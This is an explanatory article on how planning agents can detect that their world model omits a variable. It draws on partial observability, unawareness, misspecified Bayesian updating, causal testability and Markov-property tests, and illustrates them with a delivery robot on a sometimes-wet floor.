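# How agents can notice that their world model is missing variables

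## What does it mean for a world model to be missing a variable?

An artificial agent that plans ahead uses a world model to predict what its actions will lead to. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes the core idea as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. A chess program can have a perfect world model because the rules of chess are short and complete, but a robot or a medical adviser cannot. One way its model can fall short is by missing a variable, which means that something influences outcomes in the environment but has no counterpart in the model. Researchers study when an agent could detect a missing variable from the information it has, and what it should do before and after it finds one.

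Researchers do not agree on what a world model is. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that organisms carry "working models" of the world, and defines a world model as a compression of how the physical world changes, under limited computing resources. Compression discards information, so every world model omits something. Most omissions are harmless. A delivery robot, for example, does not need to know the colour of the floor tiles. An omission matters when the missing variable affects the outcome of an action, and it matters most when knowing about the variable would have changed the agent's choice.

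Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels across an office lobby many times a day. It can cross fast or slowly. Its sensors measure its position, speed and load weight, and its world model has a variable for each. Some mornings a caretaker mops the lobby, and the floor stays wet for several crossings. A fast crossing on a wet floor often ends in a slip. The robot has no sensor for wetness, and its model has no variable for it.

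### States, graphs and interventions

A variable is anything that can take one of several values. For example, load can be light or heavy, and a crossing can end in a slip or not. In the robot's model, its state is the set of values the variables have at one moment. A causal graph shows the variables as points, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The robot's graph has arrows from speed and load to slipping, but the true graph also has an arrow from wetness to slipping. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives a precise test for whether an arrow belongs in the graph. Slipping depends on wetness if, for at least one setting of all the other variables, changing wetness alone changes whether the robot slips.

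To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism as it was. In the equations, this means replacing the variable's own equation with a constant. Suppose the caretaker puts out a yellow sign whenever the floor is wet, and the robot's camera records the sign. Signs and slips will go together in the data because wetness causes both. Wetness is then a hidden confounder, an unmeasured common cause of two measured variables. Putting the sign out on a dry floor would not cause slips, and hiding it when the floor is wet would not prevent them. A model with an arrow from sign to slip would get both predictions wrong, although it would do well as long as nobody intervened on the sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes using a double-headed arrow between two variables, here sign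 and slip, to mark a common cause that the graph leaves out. Much causal reasoning assumes that no such cause exists. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, list the absence of unmeasured confounding among the key assumptions of the frameworks they review.

The Markov property concerns time. It holds when the current state and action predict the future as well as the whole history does:

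P(next state | state, action) = P(next state | state, action, everything earlier)

The lobby has the Markov property when the state includes wetness. If the state leaves wetness out, the past helps predict the next slip, because a slip one minute ago makes a wet floor more likely, and therefore another slip more likely at the same position, speed and load. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) makes the general point that transitions between the states an agent observes may lack the Markov property until the agent also observes the factor it was unaware of.

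A Markov decision process is the standard formal setting for planning: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The agent always sees the state. In a partially observed decision process it sees only an observation, whose probability depends on the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, show how an agent can cope by keeping a belief state, which is a probability for every possible state, and revising it after each step:

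new belief in s′ ∝ P(observation | s′, action) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, action) × old belief in s

The sum predicts the new state from the old belief and the action, and the factor in front weights each possible state by how well it fits the agent's latest observation. If the robot's model included a variable for wetness, this rule would increase the robot's belief that the floor is wet every time it slipped.

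### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

A model can include wetness as a latent state, a quantity that affects what happens but that no sensor reads directly. The robot can then estimate how likely it is that the floor is wet. It raises the estimate and slows down after a slip, then lowers the estimate after several fast crossings without one. Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example with four squares in a row. The third from the left is the goal, and the other three look identical to the agent, a problem called aliasing. At the start, the agent considers those three equally likely to be its location. It moves east, an action that works nine times in ten, and doesn't see the goal. Its belief that it is in the rightmost square rises from one third to 0.45, and to 0.736 after a second such move, even though that square looks the same as the other two. Both examples depend on a premise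 that Kaelbling and colleagues state at the outset, that the agent plans "given a complete and correct model of the world dynamics".

If the model leaves out wetness, two crossings with the same position, speed and load can end differently, and nothing in the robot's records distinguishes them. The model can only treat slipping as chance, at a rate averaged over wet and dry mornings. The robot is then too cautious on dry mornings and too bold on wet ones, and its slips look to it like bad luck that comes in streaks.

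Halpern and colleagues formalise a starker example, the story of the cobra bounty in colonial India. A governor is deciding whether to pay for dead cobras. In his model, a bounty leads to more hunting and so to fewer snakes, but the model omits the possibility that people will breed snakes for the money. The bounty has a value of −1 in this model and doing nothing has a value of −2, so he offers the bounty. He expects the snakes to disappear, but their number rises to its maximum and the result is −5. He has to abandon the model because it gave this outcome zero probability. No single slip forces the robot to do the same, because its model already gives slipping some probability and only the pattern of slips is odd.

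A missing variable may also never have varied, as when nobody has ever mopped the lobby. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a gas grill, whose equations relate the knob and the igniter to the flame but leave out oxygen. The equations work because oxygen has always been present. Using a model assumes that whatever it leaves out stays fixed at values that make its equations correct. If a robot has trained only in a dry building, its predictions are accurate, its errors have no pattern, and no test on its data could reveal that wetness is missing. When the building hires a caretaker who mops the lobby, the robot suddenly starts to slip. If the change lasts, it counts as novelty. A wetness sensor would not have helped much beforehand, because identical readings are compatible with wetness having any effect or none.

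The remaining possibility is that the model has every variable it needs but one of its equations is wrong. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. Ritual and sunrise are the right variables, but the tribe is wrong that one depends on the other. In the tribe's model, performing the ritual is worth 9 and skipping it is worth 0, so they never skip it, and every sunrise fits their expectations. Halpern and colleagues call this combination of belief and action a steady state, because the best action given the belief produces no evidence that would change the belief. A robot with a wetness sensor could fall into the same trap if its model predicted a slip on wet floors at any speed. It would wait for the floor to dry each time, so nothing would contradict its model and it would never learn that a slow crossing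 is safe. If something did make it cross a wet floor slowly, the prediction error would correlate with a variable it already records, and the right repair would be to re-estimate one equation rather than add a variable.

The formal distinction between a missing variable and a wrong equation is not sharp. In the formal version of the cobra story, breeding is on the list of variables, but the governor's model treats it as irrelevant, so his mistake amounts to a missing arrow. Halpern and colleagues say that such an agent can be seen as unaware of the variable, or at least of its relevance. In practice, the difference is that an agent with stored readings of a neglected variable can go back and discover that they matter, while an agent without readings cannot. Either agent may face what statisticians call misspecification, in which no hypothesis under consideration is true.

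### Unawareness and low probability

An agent is unaware of a possibility when its set of hypotheses does not contain it. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes this as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and distinguishes it from risk and ambiguity, which economists already separate. Under risk, a decision maker can list every relevant event that might happen and give each a probability. Under ambiguity, the decision maker can make the list but has difficulty assigning the probabilities, and under unawareness the list is incomplete.

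A hypothesis that is not on the robot's list has no probability, not even zero, so the robot cannot update it on evidence. It could update a hypothesis with even a very small probability. Suppose the robot gave one chance in a million to the hypothesis that some lasting condition of the floor causes slips. Twenty independent observations, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, would bring it to about even odds.

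Being unaware of an event can look like assigning it probability zero, and one referee asked Schipper whether the two differ at all. In *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper answers that an event and its negation cannot both have probability zero, but an agent can be unaware of both. Suppose someone is buying a firm that may face a lawsuit. One contract makes the buyer liable for the lawsuit, and a second makes the seller liable. A third also makes the seller liable, but the buyer pays extra if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who is certain that there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between the first two contracts and dislikes the third, because they expect to pay the extra amount. A buyer who has never thought of lawsuits sees no difference among the three. Schipper concedes that an outside analyst can reproduce this behaviour by enlarging the set of states and assigning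 some of them probability zero, but argues that those zeros are part of the analyst's model and don't represent anyone's beliefs.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini showed in 1998 that the usual model of knowledge cannot represent unawareness, a result that Schipper's survey sets out. The model has a single list of all possible states and treats "the floor is wet" as a subset of them. Suppose the robot is unaware of wetness. It is then also unaware of its own unawareness, so it does not know that it is unaware of wetness, and does not know that it lacks this knowledge. But no agent in any state knows that it is unaware of wetness in particular. The robot therefore lacks this knowledge in every state, and an agent in such a model knows whatever holds in every state. So the robot does know that it lacks this knowledge, which is a contradiction. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper avoid the contradiction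 by using several lists, some with richer vocabularies than others. The robot's list describes the lobby by position, speed and load, and the engineer's list adds wetness.

### Why ordinary learning does not fill the gap

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe Bayesian reasoning as a process of elimination. The agent starts with a large collection of possible environments and rules out those that conflict with what it observes, but it never adds new ones. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) makes the same point about standard methods for learning how to act, in which evidence never reveals a possibility outside the learner's initial hypotheses. If the robot's hypotheses differ only in the slip rate they assign to each speed and load, a thousand more crossings will give it a very precise estimate of the average slip rate for each combination,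 but that average will be wrong for both wet and dry mornings.

More data may not even make an agent's behaviour stable. Halpern and colleagues construct an agent with two options and two models. The first model gives the right-hand option a three-in-four chance of winning and the left-hand option a one-in-two chance; the second model reverses these numbers. Both options actually win half the time. When the agent keeps choosing right, it wins half the time, as the second model predicts, so it grows confident in that model and switches to the left. Winning half the time there makes it confident in the first model, so it switches back. The agent keeps switching forever, and no outcome ever rules out either model.

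Demski and Garrabrant think that starting with a bigger collection of hypotheses cannot solve this in general, because an agent that is part of its world is smaller than the world and has no room for even one fully accurate hypothesis. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a precise example with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers a vast class of computable environments. AIXI itself falls outside that class, so a world that contains a second AIXI may fall outside it too. If it does, theorems that assume the class contains the true environment no longer apply.

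A more modest version of the reply is to allow the model any number of unnamed hidden states and infer from the data how many to use. This might well be enough for good predictions about the wet lobby. Innes and Lascarides object that such methods can't handle a newly discovered action, and that a hidden state without a meaning can't be used to explain a decision or ask an expert for help. The second objection seems more important for a robot that works among people, since the caretaker could give the answer in a sentence if the robot could ask the question.

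An agent's awareness grows when it conceives of something new. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* compares this to discovering a rule halfway through a board game. The paper stresses that awareness growth differs from updating on evidence, because the agent has to set new starting probabilities over a larger set of possibilities.

### Where the problem arose

Researchers in four fields came to the problem separately and still use different terms for it. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward, it became known as partial observability. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces the formal model to work by Åström in 1965 and by Smallwood and Sondik in 1973. By 1996, when Kaelbling, Littman and Moore published their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, "incomplete perception", "perceptual aliasing" and "hidden state" all referred to the same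 difficulty. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes early remedies that either identified the ambiguous states and avoided them (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) or built up a short-term memory to tell them apart (Chrisman, 1992).

The biologist Sewall Wright began causal modelling in the 1920s. Its modern form comes mostly from Judea Pearl and from Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who worked out which causal graphs, including graphs with unmeasured common causes, are consistent with a given set of correlations.

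The study of unawareness began in computer science with Fagin and Halpern in 1988, who wanted to model agents that don't see all the consequences of what they know. Economists, beginning with Modica and Rustichini, used the idea to model people who have never thought of some contingency. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) applied it to decision processes, chiefly for actions the agent does not know it has, and claimed that unawareness of states causes no major problems. That claim is reasonable when the agent can tell that a state is new on reaching it, but less so when the new state looks like a familiar one, as a wet floor can look like a dry one. Innes and Lascarides treat missing state variables as potentially decisive.

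Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents, were concerned with what happens to an agent's goals in an ontology shift, when the basic things and variables in its model change. De Blanc (2011) pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that a goal stated in the old terms may have no definite meaning in the new ones.

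## When does a missing variable leave a trace in the data?

How the floor behaves over time determines whether the delivery robot can discover from its own records that something is missing. In a simplified example, the robot always crosses the lobby at the same speed with the same load. A crossing succeeds with probability 0.9 on a dry floor and 0.3 on a wet one, and the floor is wet half the time. A robot with no variable for wetness learns the average, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches the share of crossings that succeed in the long run.

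Suppose the floor keeps its condition from one crossing to the next with probability 0.9. After a success, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the floor was dry at 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. The floor will then be dry at the next crossing with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and that crossing will succeed with probability 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.72. The same steps after a slip give 0.125, then 0.20, then 0.42. The robot therefore succeeds 72% of the time after a success and 42% of the time after a slip, while its model predicts 60% in both cases. This means the robot's recorded states lack the Markov property. The discrepancy is easy to see, because in a hundred crossings a gap of 30 percentage points is about three times its sampling error.

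The gap shrinks as the floor's condition changes more often. If the floor keeps its condition with probability q, the gap is 0.375 × (2q − 1). At q = 0.55 it is under four percentage points, and the robot would need about 6,400 crossings to see it as clearly. At q = 0.5 the floor's condition at one crossing carries no information about the next, so the robot succeeds 60% of the time whether its previous crossing succeeded or failed. The record then has exactly the statistics of a biased coin, and no test could distinguish the lobby from the coin, however long the record.

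A variable that looks like noise can still be worth knowing about. Suppose the robot's reward is +1 for a successful crossing, −1 for a slip, and 0.1 for a detour around the lobby. If the robot can't see the floor, crossing has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it always crosses. If it could see the floor, it would cross when the floor is dry, for an average reward of 0.8, and take the detour when it is wet, because crossing would then average −0.4. Its average reward would rise to (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) calls a loss of this kind, here 0.25, irreducible regret, because no policy based on the agent's observations can avoid it. This loss arises only when the best action depends on the hidden state. If the reward for the detour were −0.5, crossing would be the better choice on any floor, and seeing the floor wouldn't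 increase the robot's reward.

Wetness also leaves no trace in the data if the floor stayed dry throughout training, as in the dry building of the previous section. The robot learns a success rate of 0.9, which is correct until a caretaker starts mopping. After that, it still expects 0.8 from each crossing but averages −0.4 on the wet ones. A wetness sensor would not have helped here before the mopping started, but on the floor without memory it would have exposed the problem within a few dozen crossings.

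### What a trace can look like

Dependence on history is the most direct trace, but it may reach further back than the agent's memory. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, uses the example of the "even process", which has two hidden states and produces a string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. The next symbol must be a 1 after an odd number of 1s, and is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1 after an even number. An agent that remembers only the last ten symbols cannot tell which case applies if all ten were 1s, and an agent with a longer memory has the same problem when the run of 1s is long enough to fill it. The next section covers statistical tests for dependence on history.

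The arrows missing from a causal graph also imply predictions. If the robot's graph has no arrow or path between the yellow sign and slipping, it implies that the two are independent at any given speed and load, and data from wet mornings will contradict that. *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (Pearl, 2013; first published 1995) points out that passive observation can refute a model only if the model constrains the data. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it fits any record, whatever variables it omits.

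Some models imply no independences and yet imply inequalities, which data can violate. Suppose a dispatcher chooses at random between two messages, "take care" and "hurry". The robot has exactly two speeds and doesn't always do what the message suggests, because hidden conditions, such as crowding, affect its speed and perhaps also its chance of slipping. According to the model, the message affects slipping only by way of speed. Economists call a variable like the message an instrument. Pearl's instrumental inequality then requires, among other things:

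P(slow and safe | "take care") + P(slow and slip | "hurry") ≤ 1

To see why, fix all the hidden conditions of one crossing. Under those conditions, a slow crossing would either be safe or end in a slip. Conditions that contribute to the first term make a slow crossing safe, and conditions that contribute to the second make it a slip, so no set of conditions can contribute to both. Because the dispatcher chooses at random, each set of conditions is equally common under either message. The two probabilities therefore describe separate parts of one whole and cannot add up to more than one. Pearl's general formula applies the same reasoning to any number of messages z, speeds x and outcomes y:

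maxₓ Σ_y [max_z P(x, y | z)] ≤ 1

Now suppose that 80% of crossings after "take care" are slow and safe, and 50% of crossings after "hurry" are slow and end in a slip. These add up to 1.3, so no hidden common cause of speed and slipping could produce them. If the messages really are random, they must affect slipping by some route that the model omits. Perhaps "hurry" also opens the street doors and lets the rain in. Pearl suggests using the inequality this way in clinical trials. If a carefully randomised trial violated it, being in the treatment group would have to affect patients by some route other than the treatment itself. Pearl also compares the inequality to Bell's inequality in quantum physics, which likewise limits the correlations that a hidden common cause can explain.

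The test detects only large effects. If the figures had been 60% and 30%, the sum would have been 0.9, and the robot could not have ruled out its model even if the doors did let the rain in. The test becomes more sensitive if the robot also assumes that "hurry" never causes it to slow down. Then any crossing that is slow after "hurry" would also have been slow after "take care", so slow slips should be at least as common after "take care". If slow slips make up 10% of crossings after "take care" and 30% after "hurry", either that assumption is wrong or the message affects slipping other than through speed.

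Even this test no longer works when the robot's speed varies continuously. Its proof relies on the fact that a probability cannot exceed one, but a probability density can exceed one. Pearl conjectured that any data would fit the model in the continuous case, and Gunsilius (2018) proved this in the most general case in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*. Sorting the speeds into "slow" and "fast" would not restore the test, because the message could still alter the robot's exact speed within each group.

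Other traces appear only when someone acts or when the surroundings change. If the caretaker puts out the sign exactly when the floor is wet, 70% of crossings with the sign end in a slip and 10% of those without it do. If someone placed the sign by tossing a coin, 40% of crossings would end in a slip with or without it. This difference between observing the sign and setting it points to a hidden confounder. In a second building where the floor is wet one time in five, the robot would succeed in 78% of its crossings instead of 60%, although nothing it records differs between the buildings. Both traces are especially valuable because they appear even on a floor without memory. A later section covers methods that use them.

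### Why Bayesian updating raises no alarm

An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule can have any of these traces in its data and fail to react. Suppose, as before, that the robot's hypotheses differ only in the fixed rate at which crossings independently succeed. If 600 of a thousand crossings succeed, the data favour a rate of 0.6 over a rate of 0.7 by more than six billion to one, and the robot becomes almost certain of 0.6. On the floor that usually keeps its condition, a model that used only the outcome of the last crossing to predict the next would typically make the same record more than 10¹⁹ times as probable as the 0.6 model does, but it is not among the robot's hypotheses. Bayes' rule divides by the total probability that those hypotheses give to the data, so any poor fit that they all share cancels out.

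In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that when no hypothesis is true, the agent's probability concentrates, under certain conditions, on the set of hypotheses closest to the truth, which Berk called the asymptotic carrier. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the true distribution's log-probability for the data exceeds the hypothesis's. For the robot, the closest hypothesis is 0.6. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) showed that, under certain conditions, the agent's probability also concentrates near the closest hypotheses when the family of hypotheses is too rich to describe with a finite number of parameters, even if the truth lies outside the family.

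Berk assumed independent observations, which excludes a floor that stays wet for a while. Shalizi extended the result to data with complicated dependence. Let h(θ) be the divergence of hypothesis θ from the truth per observation, and h* the smallest value of h(θ) among the hypotheses on the list. Under Shalizi's conditions, the probability density of θ shrinks exponentially at the rate h(θ) − h*. Because only this difference matters, h*, which measures how badly the best hypothesis does, has no effect on the agent's final beliefs.

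The carrier can contain several hypotheses, and Berk gave an example in which beliefs never settle among them. The same thing can happen to a robot that considers only success rates of 1/4 and 3/4 when the true rate is 1/2. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each failure divides them by three. When successes lead by five, the robot is 243 to 1 in favour of 3/4. Since successes and failures are equally likely, the lead wanders at random, and sooner or later the robot will be just as sure of 1/4. These reversals would give an engineer good reason to suspect the model, but each update is correct by Bayes' rule.

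The agent's own choices can make a missing variable harder to notice. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners whose actions determine what they observe, and note that these actions do not always settle down. An agent that does settle on one action may stop collecting the data it needs, as the tribe that never skipped its ritual did. If the detour paid 0.3, a robot that valued crossing at 0.2 would always take the detour and record no more crossings, even though seeing the floor would raise its average payoff from 0.3 to 0.55.

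### Comparing a model with its own simulations

Bayesian updating compares hypotheses with one another, whereas a posterior predictive check compares the fitted model directly with the data. The statistician simulates new datasets from the model and checks whether they look like the real one. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that statisticians need this step because, unlike the Bayesian agent of theory, they are almost never certain that one of their hypotheses is exactly true. They recommend checking, among other things, whether the parts of the data that the model treats as noise contain patterns.

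Their own example concerns income and voting in the United States. Their first model let states differ in how Republican they were overall but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the fitted curves against survey averages showed that this assumption was wrong. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. When they returned to the question after the 2008 election, the revised model also failed.

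The robot could run the same kind of check. In simulations from its model, the outcome changes from one crossing to the next about 48% of the time. On the floor that usually keeps its condition, the actual figure is about 34%, and fewer than 1% of simulations have so few changes. The check would flag the model, but only because it counts changes. A check on the overall success rate would find 60% in both the simulations and the data, and pass the model.

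No statistic can reveal the missing variable when the floor's current state doesn't depend on its past states, or when the floor was dry throughout training, because the model's simulations then have exactly the same distribution as the data. Passing a check also doesn't show that the model predicts the effects of interventions correctly, since the model with an arrow from sign to slip could pass on passive data. Failing a check is evidence that the model is wrong, but it doesn't identify the missing variable. Failures aren't rare, either. Gelman and Shalizi think that in social science a moderate amount of data is often enough to reject any model in use. An agent in a complicated environment would probably face the same problem, and would have to decide which failures matter enough to act on.

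### What a competent agent must have learned

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The agent makes one decision in an environment whose variables are linked by a causal graph. Before the agent picks a policy, someone intervenes by, for example, fixing a variable, shifting its value, or doing either with some probability, and the agent learns which intervention took place. If its policy is optimal after every such intervention, then in almost all environments an observer who knows the payoff function can reconstruct the graph, and all the probabilities in it, for every variable that affects the payoff. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to the regret, and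 weak causal links may be lost.

The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision flips. Suppose someone wets the floor with probability w and otherwise dries it. Crossing has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 1.2w and the detour has one of 0.1, so an optimal robot switches to the detour at w = 7/12. An observer who knows the payoffs and the success rate on a dry floor can calculate from this switching point that the success rate on a wet floor is 0.3. The observer can work out the other probabilities from other interventions.

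The robot with no variable for wetness would fail this test. It would cross the floor regardless of what it was told about it, and on a floor that was certainly wet it would lose 0.5 per trip compared with the detour. The theorem therefore implies that if a missing variable matters to the agent's payoff, then in almost all environments some intervention will make the agent perform worse than it could have. But that intervention may never have happened, so good performance to date does not prove that the model is complete. Richens and Everitt add that if the training data do not determine the causal model, the agent cannot learn it from them, and so cannot adapt. A robot that has only ever seen dry floors would have to learn about wet ones from another source.

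The theorem also takes the set of variables as given. It assumes that the set includes all common causes, and it excludes changes that add a variable to the environment. A forum post, *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, objects that the reconstructed model depends on the analyst's choice of variables. An analyst could get one causal model by questioning a person about sodium intake and blood pressure, and another by asking about diet and life expectancy, and neither model has to match the concepts the person thinks in. This seems right, and it makes the theorem less useful to an agent that does not know which variables to list. The post also objects that nobody tells a real agent about each intervention. One of the paper's authors replied that adapting without this information is strictly harder, so an agent that manages it must have learned at least as much.

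The original proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed that restriction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, varied the agent's goals instead of its environment. They offer the agent a choice between two goals, such as making a hundred crossings with at most k successes and making a hundred with more than k. If crossings succeed 60% of the time, a good agent switches from the second goal to the first when k is near 60, which reveals the success rate. For an agent that can pursue goals with up to n steps and falls short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction δ, the error in each recovered transition probability P is at most

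√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.6 and δ = 0, this comes to about 0.07 at n = 101 and 0.02 at n = 1,001. An agent that pursues only the immediate result of its action does not need to learn any of these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a version of the method recovered the probabilities with low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

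This theorem assumes that the agent observes the complete state, so it cannot be used to show that no variable is missing. On the floor without memory, 0.6 is the true transition probability for the states the robot records, so the robot could meet the theorem's conditions perfectly without any concept of wetness. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about latent variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to hidden states, but only for goals that refer to those states directly. An agent may achieve such a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that when the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden world.

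*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that, under partial observation, if two histories call for opposite bets about the future, an agent whose memory merges them must do worse than it could on at least one. Suppose a robot has made one crossing of the floor that usually keeps its condition, and must bet on whether the next will succeed. After a success it should bet yes, which wins 72% of the time, and after a slip it should bet no, which wins 58% of the time. A robot that ignores the first outcome and always bets yes wins 42% of the time after a slip, which is 28% less often than if it bet no. Its average loss over the two histories is 14%, exactly the minimum in Nayebi's theorem. On the floor without memory, every history calls for the same bet, so a robot can have zero regret without remembering any crossings.

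## How can an agent tell from its own history that its state is incomplete?

An agent can find histories that it wrongly treats alike by checking whether remembering more of its past would improve its predictions. Andrew McCallum built agents that did this in the 1990s. In *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum (1994) argued that remembering a fixed number of recent steps, though simpler, is often a poor choice. Each extra step multiplies the number of situations the agent has to learn about, while too short a memory leaves some of them ambiguous. Most tasks also need more memory at some moments than at others.

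### Splitting states when the past predicts reward

McCallum's method in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (1993) splits one of the agent's internal states in two only when the split helps the agent predict future reward. Because rewards also vary by chance, which memory cannot help predict, the agent needs a way to recognize when a difference in rewards is more than chance. McCallum's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, describes a test for this. For each action, the agent takes the rewards that followed a given state, groups them by the state it had come from, and calculates a confidence interval for each group. The intervals should overlap if the rewards vary only by chance, so when two of them don't, the agent concludes that its previous state helps predict future rewards and splits the current state. On the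 floor that usually keeps its condition, the delivery robot would find that its next crossing earns 0.44 on average after a success and −0.16 after a slip, so it would learn to treat these as two different states.

Chrisman's earlier method split a state whenever doing so helped predict the agent's next observation. McCallum preferred to predict reward, because then a simple task needs only a simple memory, even in a complicated world. A robot that tried to predict everything in its camera's view would have to remember which way each person in a lobby was walking. The drawback of predicting reward is that the agent learns nothing about a hidden variable until that variable affects its reward.

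An agent may need to separate two situations even when they call for the same action. McCallum shows this with a small maze in which turning right is best at two of the three junctions. An agent could act perfectly while treating those two as one, but one of them is worth much more than the other, and the path to it from the third junction is slightly longer. If the agent merges the two while it is still learning, it notices only the difference in path length and takes the shorter path to the less valuable junction. McCallum's rule therefore also separates situations that differ in expected reward.

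The 1993 method has difficulty discovering memories that span several steps. McCallum (1995), in *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State*, introduced a faster method that arranges memories in a tree, and *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (1996) extended it into U-Tree. Each branching point in U-Tree sorts the agent's experiences by one feature at one past step, such as whether a truck was in view two steps ago. The agent tries out new branches below the existing ones and compares the future rewards on each side with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between two distributions, not just a difference in their averages. If the difference is significant, the agent makes the branch permanent. It can also try out branches two or more levels deep to find combinations of features that predict reward only together.

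McCallum tested U-Tree on a simulated four-lane highway, where the agent steered among faster and slower trucks and could see only where it was looking. At each step, it lost 10 points if it scraped a slower truck, lost 1 point if a faster truck was honking behind it, and otherwise gained 0.1. Its sensors had more than 2,500 possible readings, and in some situations it needed to remember three steps. A fixed memory of that length would have created more than 15 billion internal states. U-Tree used 143 and drove better than a program an expert had written in two hours.

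### A test of the Markov property

McCallum's tests use only reward. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test that covers everything in the agent's recorded state and controls its false-alarm rate. The test's null hypothesis is that the recorded state has the Markov property. The alternative is that the agent needs a longer history, or that some state is hidden.

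An agent can test this, though not reliably, by training a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, then checking whether the model's errors correlate with the past. No trained model is perfect, and a flaw in the model can make the test reject the Markov property even when it holds. Suppose a model underestimates how far a robot slides at high speed. The robot's speed a moment ago resembles its speed now, so the model's errors will correlate with past speed even if the past adds nothing to a correct model.

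Shi and colleagues avoid this by training two models. The forward learner predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the backward learner predicts the previous state and action from the current ones. The test multiplies their errors and averages the products over the record. In full, with S for the state and X for the state and action together, the average is

Γ = average of [exp(iμ·S₍ₜ₊q₊₁₎) − φ(μ | X₍ₜ₊q₎)] × [exp(iν·X₍ₜ₋₁₎) − ψ(ν | Xₜ)]

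Here φ is the forward learner's prediction, ψ is the backward learner's, and q sets how many steps separate the two. The exponentials turn states into waves with randomly chosen frequencies μ and ν. Comparing many of these waves detects any form of dependence between two variables, even when the variables are uncorrelated. Shi and colleagues used 100 random pairs of frequencies and nine values of q, then compared the largest result with a threshold from simulations of what chance alone would produce.

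If the Markov property holds, Γ averages zero as long as either learner is correct, a property called double robustness. A correct forward learner has errors that average zero whatever happened earlier, so multiplying them by any function of the past still gives zero on average. The same argument applies in reverse to a correct backward learner, whose errors average zero whatever happens later. In practice both learners are slightly wrong, and the bias is roughly the product of their errors. If each is off by a tenth, the bias is about a hundredth. Shi and colleagues also train the learners on some trajectories and calculate the errors on others, so that memorising the training data cannot make a learner look accurate.

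If the test rejects, the agent can add the previous measurements and action to its state and test again, lengthening the history until the test no longer rejects. If the test still rejects at the longest history the agent will consider, Shi and colleagues conclude that the process has a hidden state.

Shi and colleagues applied this procedure to eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes. Each hour's state consisted of the person's average blood glucose, carbohydrate intake and exercise, and the action was the amount of insulin. The p-values for histories of one, two, three and four hours were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so at a significance level of 0.01 the procedure stopped at four hours. They then learned insulin policies from three patients and evaluated them on the other three, for all twenty ways of dividing the group. The estimated value was −90.8 with a one-hour history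 and −52.6 with four hours, the best of the ten lengths they tried. Eight hours was close, at −54.9. With only six patients, this is weak evidence that four hours is the best length, but much better evidence that one hour is too short.

In simulations of 10 to 20 patients whose glucose depended on the past four hours, the test's false-alarm rate was close to its nominal level, and the test detected too-short histories more often as the number of patients grew. In almost all cases, policies learned with the selected history length did about as well as, or better than, policies learned with any fixed length.

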